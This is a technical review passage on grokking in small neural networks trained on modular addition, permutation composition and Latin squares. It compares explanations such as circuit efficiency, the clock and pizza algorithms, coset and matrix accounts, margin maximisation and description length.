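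Another possible cause is the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, divides the exponential of the right answer's logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. If a wrong answer's logit is about 17 below the right one's, its exponential is less than a ten-millionth as large, and adding it to the sum in standard 32-bit arithmetic can leave the sum unchanged. If this happens for every wrong answer, the computed probability of the right answer is exactly 1 and the gradient on its logit is zero, even if the network has only memorised its examples. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto et al., 2025) connects grokking with numerical limits.

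| Explanation | What holds up generalisation | What should shorten the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | the general circuit takes time to form and replace memorisation | more data or stronger weight decay |
| Large initial weights | the weights take time to shrink | smaller initial weights |
| Lazy training | the network fits the data before its features change | starting to learn features earlier |
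| Limited precision | rounding removes the gradient | more precise arithmetic |

### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues consider the biggest limitation of their explanation to be that grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' division run. They suggest that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does. This would explain why reducing weight decay slows grokking but does not always prevent it.

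One such effect is margin maximisation, which Mohamadi and colleagues list among the late-training tendencies in Lyu and colleagues' account. In some kinds of network, continued training increases the right answer's smallest lead over the other answers, relative to the size of the weights. This resembles a preference for efficient circuits. The efficiency and lazy-training accounts are therefore partly compatible, since a network may have to learn new features before it can build an efficient circuit.

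Instability in training could have a similar effect. Thilak and colleagues linked grokking without weight decay to "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss that can occur with optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight. Nanda and colleagues saw slingshots in their two-layer transformers and produced them in a one-layer transformer by calculating the loss less precisely. This shows that limited precision can disturb training, but not that it delays generalisation. Many of their one-layer transformers grokked without slingshots, though these had weight decay or another form of regularisation.

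A delay can also arise without any of these effects. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) studied a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one weak feature that always reveals the label, and hundreds of random features unrelated to it. One experiment used 400 examples and 360 random features, so the model could quickly fit the training labels from chance correlations between the random features and the labels.

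The model multiplies the weak feature by two weights, u and v. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so if both start small, the feature's influence grows slowly at first. This growth takes longer when the feature is weaker. The model grokked without weight decay.

Too much weight decay prevented it from generalising. If λ is the strength of weight decay and ε the strength of the useful feature, the feature's final influence is

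1 − λ/(εq), or 0 if this is negative

An influence of 1 means the feature fully determines the answer. q is the share of the variation in the labels that the random features cannot fit, about 0.1 in this experiment. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, the final influence is 0, and the model failed to generalise, as the formula predicts. With a feature ten times as strong, the influence is 0.9, and the model grokked. In this setting, weight decay works against the useful feature, the opposite of its role in circuit efficiency.

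### Similar curves, different causes

The same model can grok for another reason. With 395 random features, nearly one for each example, the weights on those features take much longer to settle. The model may have almost finished learning the useful feature while the remaining weights on the random ones still cause errors on new examples. Gning and Dohmatob point out that different causes can produce similar learning curves. However, their model receives the useful feature as an input, while a transformer has to build its waves from separate symbols.

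Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, proves that the delay between fitting the training data and generalising can be of any length even if a network's features never change. The network may learn some parts of a solution faster than others, and those parts may be enough to fit the training data. A long delay alone is therefore not evidence that a network has moved from lazy to rich training.

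A sudden jump in accuracy doesn't show that the network itself changed suddenly. Suppose the right answer's score slowly rises from 0.01 below that of the highest-scoring wrong answer to 0.01 above it, at about the same time on every unseen example. Accuracy jumps from 0 to 100%, although the outputs have hardly changed. Amir constructs cases in which the delay before the jump grows longer and the jump grows more abrupt, while the average squared error barely changes during the jump. He also shows that you generally can't predict from training behaviour alone whether or when a network will generalise, because that also depends on the new examples.

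The restricted and excluded losses test what the logits depend on, so they give direct evidence that one particular circuit was growing in Nanda and colleagues' networks. An accuracy curve could not provide that evidence.

### After the jump

A network can keep changing long after it has generalised. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured the effective rank of networks' embeddings, which is roughly the number of independent directions they use. When MLPs trained on modular arithmetic generalised, their effective rank was three to five times its final value, and it took at least 10,000 more steps to settle. In transformers, the effective rank at that point was typically 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value.

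Measuring complexity only at the jump in accuracy can hide important differences between networks. Truong compared two MLPs with slightly different limits on their weight norm. At the jump, their effective ranks were about 46 and 48, which suggested almost equal complexity. After much longer training, the first network still had an effective rank of about 42 and had only partly generalised, while the second network's rank had fallen to about 12.

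How much a network has changed by the time of grokking depends on its architecture and on what is measured. In one transformer, 87% of the fall in effective rank had happened by then. When Truong added only LayerNorm, which rescales the numbers passing through a network, the share fell to 25%. Truong also cites work by Sivasankar in which a measure of how well a network's waves match up reached its later level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. A circuit can therefore be working before grokking while the embedding still contains much that training will later remove.

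Generalisation may not last. Truong reports that Prakash and Martin trained networks far beyond the point of grokking and found that accuracy on unseen examples could collapse to chance while training accuracy stayed perfect, which they call "anti-grokking". Unlike ungrokking, which results from removing training examples, this collapse came from training for longer. Circuit efficiency does not predict it for a network that has weight decay and enough data, since the general circuit should remain the more efficient one. Varma and colleagues saw a milder unexplained change in their network with 1,532 pairs, whose test loss began to rise again after 32 million epochs.

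## Different circuits for the same task

The clock algorithm has to multiply waves that depend on a by waves that depend on b, and attention did part of that multiplication in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested what a network learns when attention can't do this. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, and in some of them they fixed the attention so that it always copied the two numbers in equal amounts. These networks also learned to add perfectly and arranged the numbers on circles, but they combined the numbers using a different method, which the paper calls the pizza algorithm.

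### The pizza algorithm

Both algorithms turn a and b into two points on a circle. The clock algorithm adds the angles of the points, while the pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the points, which lies inside the circle.

On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 2 and 4 and 1 and 5 both add up to 6, and both have their midpoint in the direction of 3. The pair 8 and 10 also gives 6 once 12 is subtracted from the sum, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. Every pair that gives 6 has its midpoint on the line through 3 and 9. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network only needs to find the line nearest to the midpoint. The area nearest to any one line is a pair of opposite slices, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza.

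For a wave of frequency k, with w = 2πk/p as before, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

The term in brackets gives a direction at half the angle of a + b. The factor in front gives the distance from the centre, and if it is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side. The network therefore has to double the angle and ignore which side the midpoint is on. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t. Two neurons that output zero for negative inputs can compute an absolute value, one for x and one for −x, so the pizza algorithm doesn't need to multiply anything that depends on a by anything that depends on b.

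The approximation is crude with only two terms. At 22.5 degrees, it gives 0.54 instead of 0.71. Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of one pizza network without attention and found 44 neurons used for a single circle. Together, these neurons matched the wave closely.

The final score for a candidate answer c is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are.

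### Pairs on opposite sides of the circle

That factor is the pizza algorithm's weakness. If a and b are opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. On the 12-hour face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers but the same midpoint.

No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is 59, but some come close. One of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks used frequencies 17, 3 and 44. At frequency 17, two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite, so the factor falls to 0.03. Each frequency orders the numbers differently around its circle, so the same pair has a factor of 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings, the network got 32.8% of all pairs right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while a clock network with three got 100%.

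The pizza network also had a backup for each circle, which Zhong and colleagues call an accompanying pizza. The backup doubles every angle, so two points 180 degrees apart on the original circle coincide, and their midpoint is as far from the centre as possible. The backups mattered more early in training. After 600 epochs, removing one backup from a network lowered its accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. In the finished network, removing all of them lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that weight decay had made the backups redundant by then, but did not test this.

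### Telling the clock from the pizza

Both kinds of network answer every pair correctly, so Zhong and colleagues had to look at their logits and gradients.

"The Clock and the Pizza" first measures how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The pizza averages the two embeddings, so the same change to either one has the same effect. The clock multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The paper then measures how much the correct answer's logit depends on the gap between a and b. This measure, called distance irrelevance, is 0 if the gap alone determines that logit and close to 1 if the gap makes no difference.

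| Measure | Fixed attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two gradients | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Finally, they compared the formulas with the logits of the fixed-attention network, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, and the clock formula explained 75%, although the network wasn't using the clock. A reasonably good fit is therefore weak evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm, unless someone has also tested how well the alternatives fit.

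### Which networks learn which algorithm

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed fixed and ordinary attention. At a width of 128, networks with mostly fixed attention learned the pizza algorithm and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm, with a sharp change between the two. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock algorithm, perhaps because extra width benefits the other layers more than attention.

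A network with fully ordinary attention can still learn the pizza method instead of the clock. Zhong and colleagues obtained such a pizza network at a width of 1,024 after several tries. They also saw a pizza-like pattern early in the training of a clock network, but the pattern gradually disappeared.

Many networks matched neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that passed the team's strict test for circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later work, so the clock and the pizza may not be the most common solutions, although they are the best understood.

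### Shuffling instead of adding

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. Every step can be undone, and the rule gives the same result however you bracket a longer combination. Another example is the set of permutations of five objects, the 120 ways of rearranging them. You combine two permutations by carrying out one and then the other.

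Unlike in addition, the order matters. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

Power and colleagues had already shown that networks can grok the composition of permutations. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the task as completing the group's multiplication table. It trains networks on 40% of the 14,400 pairs of permutations and tests them on the other 8,640, which combine the same permutations in new ways.

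Two teams reverse-engineered networks of the same design trained on this task and reached different conclusions. The networks had separate embeddings for the two permutations, one hidden layer of neurons, and no attention.

### The case for matrices

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) argues that these networks work with matrices, which are grids of numbers. A 5 × 5 matrix of 0s and 1s can record where a permutation moves each of five objects. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. Mathematicians call such a translation into matrices a representation. More compact representations include the "standard" representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices, and the "sign" representation, which uses a single number. The sign is 1 if a permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

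According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network does the following:

1. The embeddings turn the permutations a and b into matrices.
2. The neurons multiply the two matrices.
3. For every candidate c, the output weights multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum is largest when c is the right answer, because c then exactly undoes the combined permutation.

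For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. The diagonal entries add up to 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score, so the clock is a special case of this algorithm.

Chughtai and colleagues used the same kinds of tests as Nanda and colleagues. In their main network, the diagonal sums for the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign. The team could also read the product matrices from the neurons with almost no error, and replacing the neurons' activity with the exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the standard product matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the loss from random guessing.

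The algorithm fits the neurons assigned to the standard representation less well, because the product matrix accounted for only 11% of their variation. Most of the rest came from the separate matrices of a and b, which the algorithm does not use after the multiplication. Chughtai and colleagues showed that removing the contributions of these separate matrices did not change the loss, and suggest that they are a side effect of multiplying with neurons that cut off at zero.

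Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks varied in which representations they learned and how many. Most learned two, typically sign and standard. The researchers conclude that networks share a general method but differ somewhat arbitrarily in its details, which they call weak universality.

### The case for cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found no evidence of matrix multiplication in the same kind of network, except for multiplication of the permutations' signs. Instead, most neurons received only a few distinct values from each input permutation, depending on which coset the permutation belonged to.

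A coset is a block of a group. For example, the 120 permutations of five objects fall into five blocks of 24, according to where they move the object in position 5. Each block is a coset because its members differ only in where they move the other four objects.

A neuron can use these blocks to test whether two permutations together move an object from position 5 to position 1. The first moves the object from position 5 to some position k, and the second moves whatever is in some position m to position 1. The object ends up in position 1 only if k and m are the same.

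In Stander and colleagues' example, the first permutation contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron, depending on k. The second contributes the same five values with opposite signs, depending on m. The total is zero only if k = m. Since the neuron also outputs zero for negative totals, the network needs a second neuron with all the signs reversed. Both neurons output zero when the object reaches position 1, and at least one is active when it doesn't. Their activity lowers the score of every candidate that would move the object there. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and final positions, and together they identify the permutation.

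Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of this group (smaller groups within it, each with its own cosets) for the one that best explained each neuron. They did this for 128 trained networks, and for 100 more trained on permutations of six objects. More than 99% of the neurons were at least somewhat concentrated on cosets, and most were almost perfectly so. Removing the neurons not concentrated on cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks, and the other two still reached 98% and 99%.

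They also changed the networks in ways for which their account makes specific predictions:

| Change | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.00000197 |
| Swap the embeddings of the two permutations | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of one permutation's contribution | 0% | about 22.4 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 0.00000197 |
| Replace the neurons' cut-off at zero with the absolute value | 100% | 0.0000000000004 |

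The absolute value improved the loss because each neuron then outputs the size of its total, positive or negative, which is zero only when k = m. Stander and colleagues point out that the matrix account does not predict this improvement.

### Why both explanations fitted

Much of the disagreement is possible because the two accounts predict the same logits. Both rank each candidate c by the number of positions in which it agrees with the right answer. In the matrix account, this count is the sum on the diagonal when the matrices are 5 × 5 grids of 0s and 1s. With the standard 4 × 4 matrices, the sum is one lower for every candidate, so the ranking is the same. In the coset account, the count is the number of cosets that c shares with the right answer. The right answer scores 5, and every other candidate scores at most 3, because two different permutations differ in at least two positions.

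The evidence from inside the network also fits both accounts, for a similar reason. Chughtai and colleagues used a version of the Fourier transform for groups to look for representations. Stander and colleagues show that a neuron whose values depend only on certain cosets will also look concentrated on particular representations under that transform, even if the network contains no matrices. Chughtai and colleagues' ablations removed parts that are essential under both accounts, so the results could not distinguish between them.

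### Combining the two accounts

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue that both teams missed part of the structure. They say the network does contain a representation, but its matrices act on a small, fixed set of vectors, and each matrix only rearranges those vectors. The vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron for permutations of four objects, or five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions for permutations of five.

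Each neuron uses two vectors from the set. One permutation moves the first vector to a place in the set, and the inverse of the other permutation moves the second. The neuron then computes the difference between their new positions along a fixed direction, which is zero if both vectors land in the same place. Stander and colleagues described this test, and their values from −4 to 4 correspond to the positions of the five vectors along that direction.

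Wu and colleagues add that the neurons within a circuit are coordinated, which neither earlier account had identified. Every pair of vectors has a neuron, all the neurons use the same fixed direction, and each neuron's output weights match its pair. As a result, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, not on which two permutations the network received.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. You can establish a network's accuracy without understanding it by running it on every input, but if you know how it works, you should be able to guarantee a good score with less computation. Their program builds an idealised network from an explanation, calculates the margin by which its right answers beat the alternatives, and checks that the real network's logits never differ enough from the idealised ones to change the answer. The program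 can't overstate the real network's accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong.

With the new explanation, the program ran three times as fast as testing every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The researchers could not obtain any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete, at least for those 45%. For the other networks, the explanation may be missing something, or the program may be too cautious in allowing for errors.

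### One abstract algorithm?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose that the clock, pizza and coset circuits are versions of one algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, and only one number below 91 belongs to both cosets.

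The Chinese remainder theorem can split addition modulo 91 into addition modulo 7 and addition modulo 13, because 91 = 7 × 13. It can't do this for 59 or 113, which are prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that a neuron responds to similarly.

If a neuron with frequency 17 and modulus p = 59 responds most strongly to 0, it responds 99% as strongly to 7, because 17 × 7 = 119, one more than two full turns of 59. It responds slightly less strongly to 14, less still to 21, and so on. The numbers that activate the neuron are neighbours if you go around the circle in steps of 7, and they form its approximate coset. With frequency 11 and modulus 66, the response depends only on the remainder after dividing by 6, so the coset is exact.

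Neurons with one frequency narrow the answer down to one approximate coset, those with another frequency to a different one, and the right answer belongs to all of them. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. They also calculate how many frequencies a network needs. If it uses m random frequencies with equal weight, the right answer leads every other one by more than δm with a probability of at least ρ, provided that

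m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

Here n is the modulus and δ is a number between 0 and 1. For n = 113 and δ = 0.1, four random frequencies are enough for at least a 50% chance, and six for a 90% chance. These counts are consistent with the three to five key frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' networks trained with weight decay. Doubling the modulus adds about 0.6 to the number required.

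McCracken and colleagues tested the account on MLPs, clock transformers and pizza transformers with one to four layers. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for both prime and composite moduli. In the first layer, a single wave fitted each neuron very well in every architecture, and in most settings the team could replace the neurons with these waves without losing accuracy. With a modulus of 66, frequencies that give exact cosets were more common in every architecture.

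McCracken and colleagues also found that whether a network uses a few frequencies or all of them depends on its architecture. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings used every distinct frequency, a number equal to about half the modulus. Adding either trainable embeddings or another layer reduced this to a handful. They do not know why, so the finding narrows the question Rangamani left open but does not answer it.

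### How much the abstract account explains

The abstract account covers a lot of variation partly because it omits many details. A neuron that follows a wave and cuts off at zero is always active on one stretch of its circle, and that stretch is an approximate coset by definition. Finding approximate cosets in the first layer therefore adds little to the earlier finding that neurons follow waves. The number of frequencies and the preference for exact cosets are more informative because they could have turned out differently.

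The account also doesn't distinguish the clock from the pizza, which behave differently when a network loses some of its frequencies. In that case, the pizza fails when a and b are nearly opposite, while the clock's accuracy doesn't depend on the gap between them. In deeper transformers, single waves were not enough to describe the later layers, so McCracken and colleagues added waves in a + b.

It is unclear how the account applies to the networks that Zhong and colleagues could not classify. Zhong and colleagues tested for circles in the embeddings, while McCracken and colleagues fitted individual neurons, so some of those networks may still contain simple waves.

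For permutations, McCracken and colleagues rely on the coset circuits that Stander and colleagues reported, but Wu and colleagues consider those circuits an incomplete explanation. McCracken and colleagues did not test groups between the extremes of modular addition and permutations, and they present universality across all groups as a conjecture.

### How noisy neurons produce the right answer

He and colleagues worked out how individual neurons combine in the two-layer network mentioned earlier, which adds modulo 23 and has 512 single-frequency neurons. The neurons covered all 11 distinct frequencies for p = 23, with similar strength.

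If each neuron squares its input, one with input phase φ contributes the following to the score of candidate c, up to a constant:

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

Only the first term in the brackets always peaks at the right answer. As in Gromov's solution, the other two depend on φ and cancel when the network sums neurons with different phases. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, since different neurons boost different wrong answers.

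The factor in front is the pizza's factor squared, and it does not cancel. Multiplying it by the first term gives

½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼cos(w(2b − c))

Every frequency therefore also supports the wrong answers 2a and 2b, half as strongly as the right one. For 3 + 8, the sum over all 11 frequencies gives these relative scores:

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| 11, the right answer | 10.5 |
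| 6 and 16, twice each input | 4.75 |
| each of the other 20 | −1 |

He and colleagues call this a flawed indicator, because a perfect indicator would be 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others. The false peaks do no harm if the weights are large enough, because turning scores into probabilities magnifies the right answer's lead. If a = b, the false peaks coincide with the right answer and add to its score.

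The proof assumes neurons that square their inputs and a perfect balance between frequencies, while the trained network used neurons that set negative inputs to zero. To test whether this difference matters, He and colleagues replaced the neurons' function after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squares, fourth powers or absolute values, but fell to about 4%, which is chance, with x or x³. The function used in training equals half of x plus half of |x|, and the x terms cancel across the neurons, so only the absolute value matters.

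This result also weakens one argument for coset circuits. The absolute value lowered the loss here too, although 23 is prime, so the only cosets are single numbers and the whole group. So the improvement that Stander and colleagues found isn't by itself evidence of exact cosets.

### Initial weights decide the frequency

Before training, each neuron's weights are random and contain some of every frequency. He and colleagues found that two properties of these initial weights determine which frequency takes over: how strong the frequency already is in the neuron, and how far its output phase is from twice its input phase, the relation that the trained neurons settle on. A stronger and better-aligned frequency grows faster, and its lead increases until it dominates the neuron. He and colleagues compare the initial weights to lottery tickets.

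They proved this for neurons that square their inputs, starting from small random weights and early in training, when the neurons develop almost independently. The result may explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks had different key frequencies when only the starting weights differed. But it does not explain why a whole transformer keeps only a few frequencies, since the neurons in this network covered all 11.

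He and colleagues also trained the network on 75% of the pairs, with weight decay, and it grokked. During memorisation, it first learned the pairs that appeared in training in both orders, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. Its accuracy on the other training pairs dropped to zero before it memorised them. Because the network treats both inputs alike, it could then also answer the test pairs that had appeared in training in reverse order, about 70% of the test set, but it still failed on the rest. Accuracy on unseen pairs can therefore be high before a network has learned to add, unless the researchers hold back both orders of each test pair.

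After that, the leading frequency in each neuron kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominated, and accuracy on unseen pairs slowly approached 100%.

The scale of the initial weights also matters. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, trained networks to add modulo 113 and changed only the scale of the initial weights, so that some grokked and others learned steadily. Both groups developed neurons tuned to single frequencies. But the networks with the smallest initial weights could lose many more of their weights before accuracy dropped. This difference depended on the training settings and disappeared with larger batches.

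### Which tables have only good solutions

If many circuits fit the same training examples, some may generalise while others don't, so a few successful training runs can't show that every solution does. *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mathematically analyses all the solutions with the smallest possible weight norm, as an idealised version of where training with weight decay ends up.

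A Latin square is a table in which each symbol occurs exactly once in every row and every column. The multiplication table of any group is a Latin square, but most Latin squares do not come from groups. Gu and colleagues imagine training a network on a random sample of the cells. They call the result "all-good" if every smallest-norm solution reaches a chosen accuracy on the hidden cells, "no-good" if none does, and "mixed" if only some do.

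They prove that groups in which order doesn't matter, such as modular addition, become all-good as the table grows, whatever fixed share of the cells the network is trained on. The proof starts from a network built from waves that gets the whole table right with weights of a known norm, so the smallest-norm solution can't have a larger one. Too few wrong solutions have norms that small for one of them to match a large random sample of the cells. Networks may therefore find different circuits for addition, but in this idealised setting nearly all their answers will be the same.

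Random Latin squares behave in the opposite way. For any fixed accuracy above zero, the probability that any learning method reaches it on the hidden cells goes to zero as the table grows, because the visible cells don't contain enough information about the hidden ones. A preference for small weights helps only if the table has structure that a network can express with small weights.

Gu and colleagues also trained networks on tables made by shuffling the rows, columns and symbols of the table for addition modulo 97. Written as a polynomial, one of these tables has 9,118 terms, about as many as a random table. All 30 networks trained on shuffled addition still grokked, with a median final accuracy of 100%. The 24 networks trained on random squares memorised their training cells and ended with accuracy below 0.14%, worse than chance, because predicting a symbol already seen in the same row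 or column is always wrong. The length of the polynomial is a poor measure of how hard the table is to learn, because the network can undo the shuffling by rearranging its embeddings and output weights.

The theorem does not cover permutations, where order matters, and nobody has shown that the trained networks have the smallest possible norm. The timing of grokking also varied widely on shuffled addition, and the random seed used in training accounted for about 93% of the variation.

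In further experiments with tables of 64 symbols, networks tended to learn a coarse part of the answer before the exact one. For addition modulo 64, a coarse part could be whether the answer is odd or even. A network at that stage has learned a correct partial rule, like the parity rule for 24 + 37, but can't yet work out the exact sum.

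## Whether grokked circuits are simple or convoluted

In many programming languages, addition modulo 113 is a single expression, (a + b) % 113. Nanda and colleagues' transformer gets the same answers with cosines at five frequencies, trigonometric identities and hundreds of neurons. This contrast suggests an argument that training does not find simple solutions:

- A one-line program computes modular addition.
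- The trained networks use waves and trigonometric identities instead.
- If training found the simplest program that fits the data, it would have found the one-line program or something close to it.
- Therefore, training does not find the simplest program.

The first two premises are true of the networks that researchers have reverse-engineered. Whether the third is true depends on the language in which you measure a program's length. The remainder operator takes one character only because the designers of the language and the processor have already implemented the computation.

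Some grokking researchers take the opposite view. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, argue that a network generalises when it finds "a simpler underlying pattern" in the data. Yip and colleagues think the ability to generalise suggests that networks implement "simpler, low-rank algorithms", meaning algorithms that use few independent directions. Neither team measures simplicity by lines of code, so their view and the argument could both be right. Results on another task, parity, also support the argument's conclusion, because Shaw and colleagues' training runs never came close to the short solution they had compiled by hand.

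### The ordinary method as a circuit

An obvious reply is that a transformer has no remainder operator, so the one-line program is not really available to it. But the ordinary method needs only two neurons:

1. The embedding stores each number as its value, and attention adds the two values to give a + b.
2. One neuron computes a + b − 112 and another computes a + b − 113, and both replace negative results with zero. The first minus the second is 1 if the total is at least 113, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 113 times this difference from a + b gives the remainder, r.
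3. The output weights give each candidate c the logit 2rc − c². This equals r² − (r − c)², so it is highest when c = r.

For 80 + 60, the neurons output 28 and 27, so r = 140 − 113 = 27. Candidate 27 gets a logit of 729, and candidates 26 and 28 get 728.

The ordinary method is therefore short even when written in the network's own operations, and it uses far fewer neurons than the networks do. But it needs very large logits to separate neighbouring answers. The right answer's logit is only 1 above its nearest rival's, while the highest and lowest logits can be 12,544 apart. With five equally weighted waves, the lead is 2.41 and the logits are at most 10 apart. To make the right answer 100 times as likely as its nearest rival, the ordinary method needs logits that span about 58,000, compared with about 19 for the waves. Logits that large require large weights, which weight decay penalises.

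This gives a possible reason why training avoids the ordinary method, but doesn't show that it is the actual one. Zhong and colleagues found some networks that had arranged the numbers along a line, but didn't work out what those networks compute.

### Why waves suit shifts on a circle

Adding b modulo 113 moves every number b places around a circle. A network that represents the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols has to handle each of the 12,769 pairs separately. Using sines and cosines instead avoids this because, by the angle-addition identities, a shifted wave is a weighted sum of the sine and cosine of the same frequency.

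A list of 113 values, one for each number, can be rewritten as a constant and 56 pairs of waves (1 + 2 × 56 = 113). Every shift then rotates each pair independently of the others, and no choice of patterns can split the problem into smaller independent pieces. The network needs only four products for each frequency, such as cos(wa) cos(wb), or 20 products for five frequencies.

The wave method also needs no special case for totals of 113 or more. The ordinary method needs its two neurons to handle these totals, and the parity rule in the first section fails on them. So the wave method is roundabout for someone who has a remainder operator, but fairly direct for a network that has to build everything from sums and products.

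### Weight norm and margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, prove that the wave solution has the largest possible margin among networks with the same weight norm. The margin is the right answer's smallest lead over any other answer.

Their network has one layer of neurons that square their inputs, as Gromov's does. They prove that if it has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, its largest possible margin on the full addition table is

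√(2/27) / (√p × (p − 1))

Any network that reaches this margin must have a single frequency in each neuron, and the phases must satisfy Gromov's condition, φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. Eight neurons for each frequency, or 448 in total, are enough when p = 113.

Morwani and colleagues also describe a rival network that works as a stored table, with two neurons for each pair of inputs. Together, the two neurons output 1 for the right answer on that pair and 0 otherwise. For p = 113, the table takes 25,538 neurons. It gets every answer right, but even with the best scaling of its weights, its margin is 2/(3√3 × p²). At p = 113, the waves' margin is about 7.6 times as large. A neuron's output grows with the cube of its weights here, so the table needs about twice the weight norm to match that margin.

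To check whether training approaches this optimum, Morwani and colleagues trained a network with 500 neurons on addition modulo 71, with a small penalty on the weights. The network reached the predicted margin, and each neuron ended up using almost only one frequency. In a similar network whose neurons output zero for negative inputs, which the proof does not cover, a single frequency typically accounted for about 90% of a neuron's embedding.

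If "simplest" means the smallest weight norm for a given margin, these results turn the argument from convolution around. The waves are the simplest solution, and training found them. But the theorem covers a narrower case than grokking:

- It assumes that the network trains on every pair, so there are no unseen examples to generalise to.
- It describes the best solution, not how gradient descent gets there. The link to training is an earlier theorem about the lowest point of the penalised loss as the penalty shrinks towards zero.
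- It uses an unusual norm, which cubes the length of each neuron's list of weights before adding them up. Ordinary weight decay adds up the squares of all the weights.
- The best solution uses every frequency, while Nanda and colleagues' transformer uses five.

The mismatch in the number of frequencies means the theorem cannot describe that transformer as a whole. Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result for permutations of up to five objects. The best solution there also uses every representation except the trivial one, but most of Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned only two.

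According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), precisely how these waves emerge is still an open question. The paper studies a two-layer network with squared inputs and predicts that the waves appear one at a time, with the loss staying nearly flat in between. This network receives each number as a shifted copy of the same pattern, which already contains three waves of different strengths, whereas a network that receives unrelated symbols has to learn the circular order.

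### Description length

A table of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits, far more than the algorithm in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. When they replaced the network's logits with a weighted sum of five cosines, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047. Choosing five of the 56 frequencies takes about 22 bits, and giving each a three-digit weight takes about 50 more. With the formula included, the full description is slightly longer than (a + b) % 113.

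The trained network has about 227,000 weights, which take over 7 million bits to store at standard precision, more than 80 times as many as the table. Most of those bits must be unnecessary, since five cosines perform the task better. In the ablations, removing the unused frequencies also lowered the loss, so training did not reach a solution that was both simpler and more accurate.

Weight decay does not remove all this excess because a network with a small norm doesn't necessarily have a short description. Suppose you split one ReLU neuron into two copies and divide the incoming and outgoing weights of each by √2. Each copy then produces half of the original output and has half of the original squared norm. The total output and total squared norm stay the same, so weight decay doesn't favour the smaller network. DeMoss and colleagues also point out that a network whose weights are all 10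 is no more complex than one whose weights are all 1, although its norm is ten times as large.

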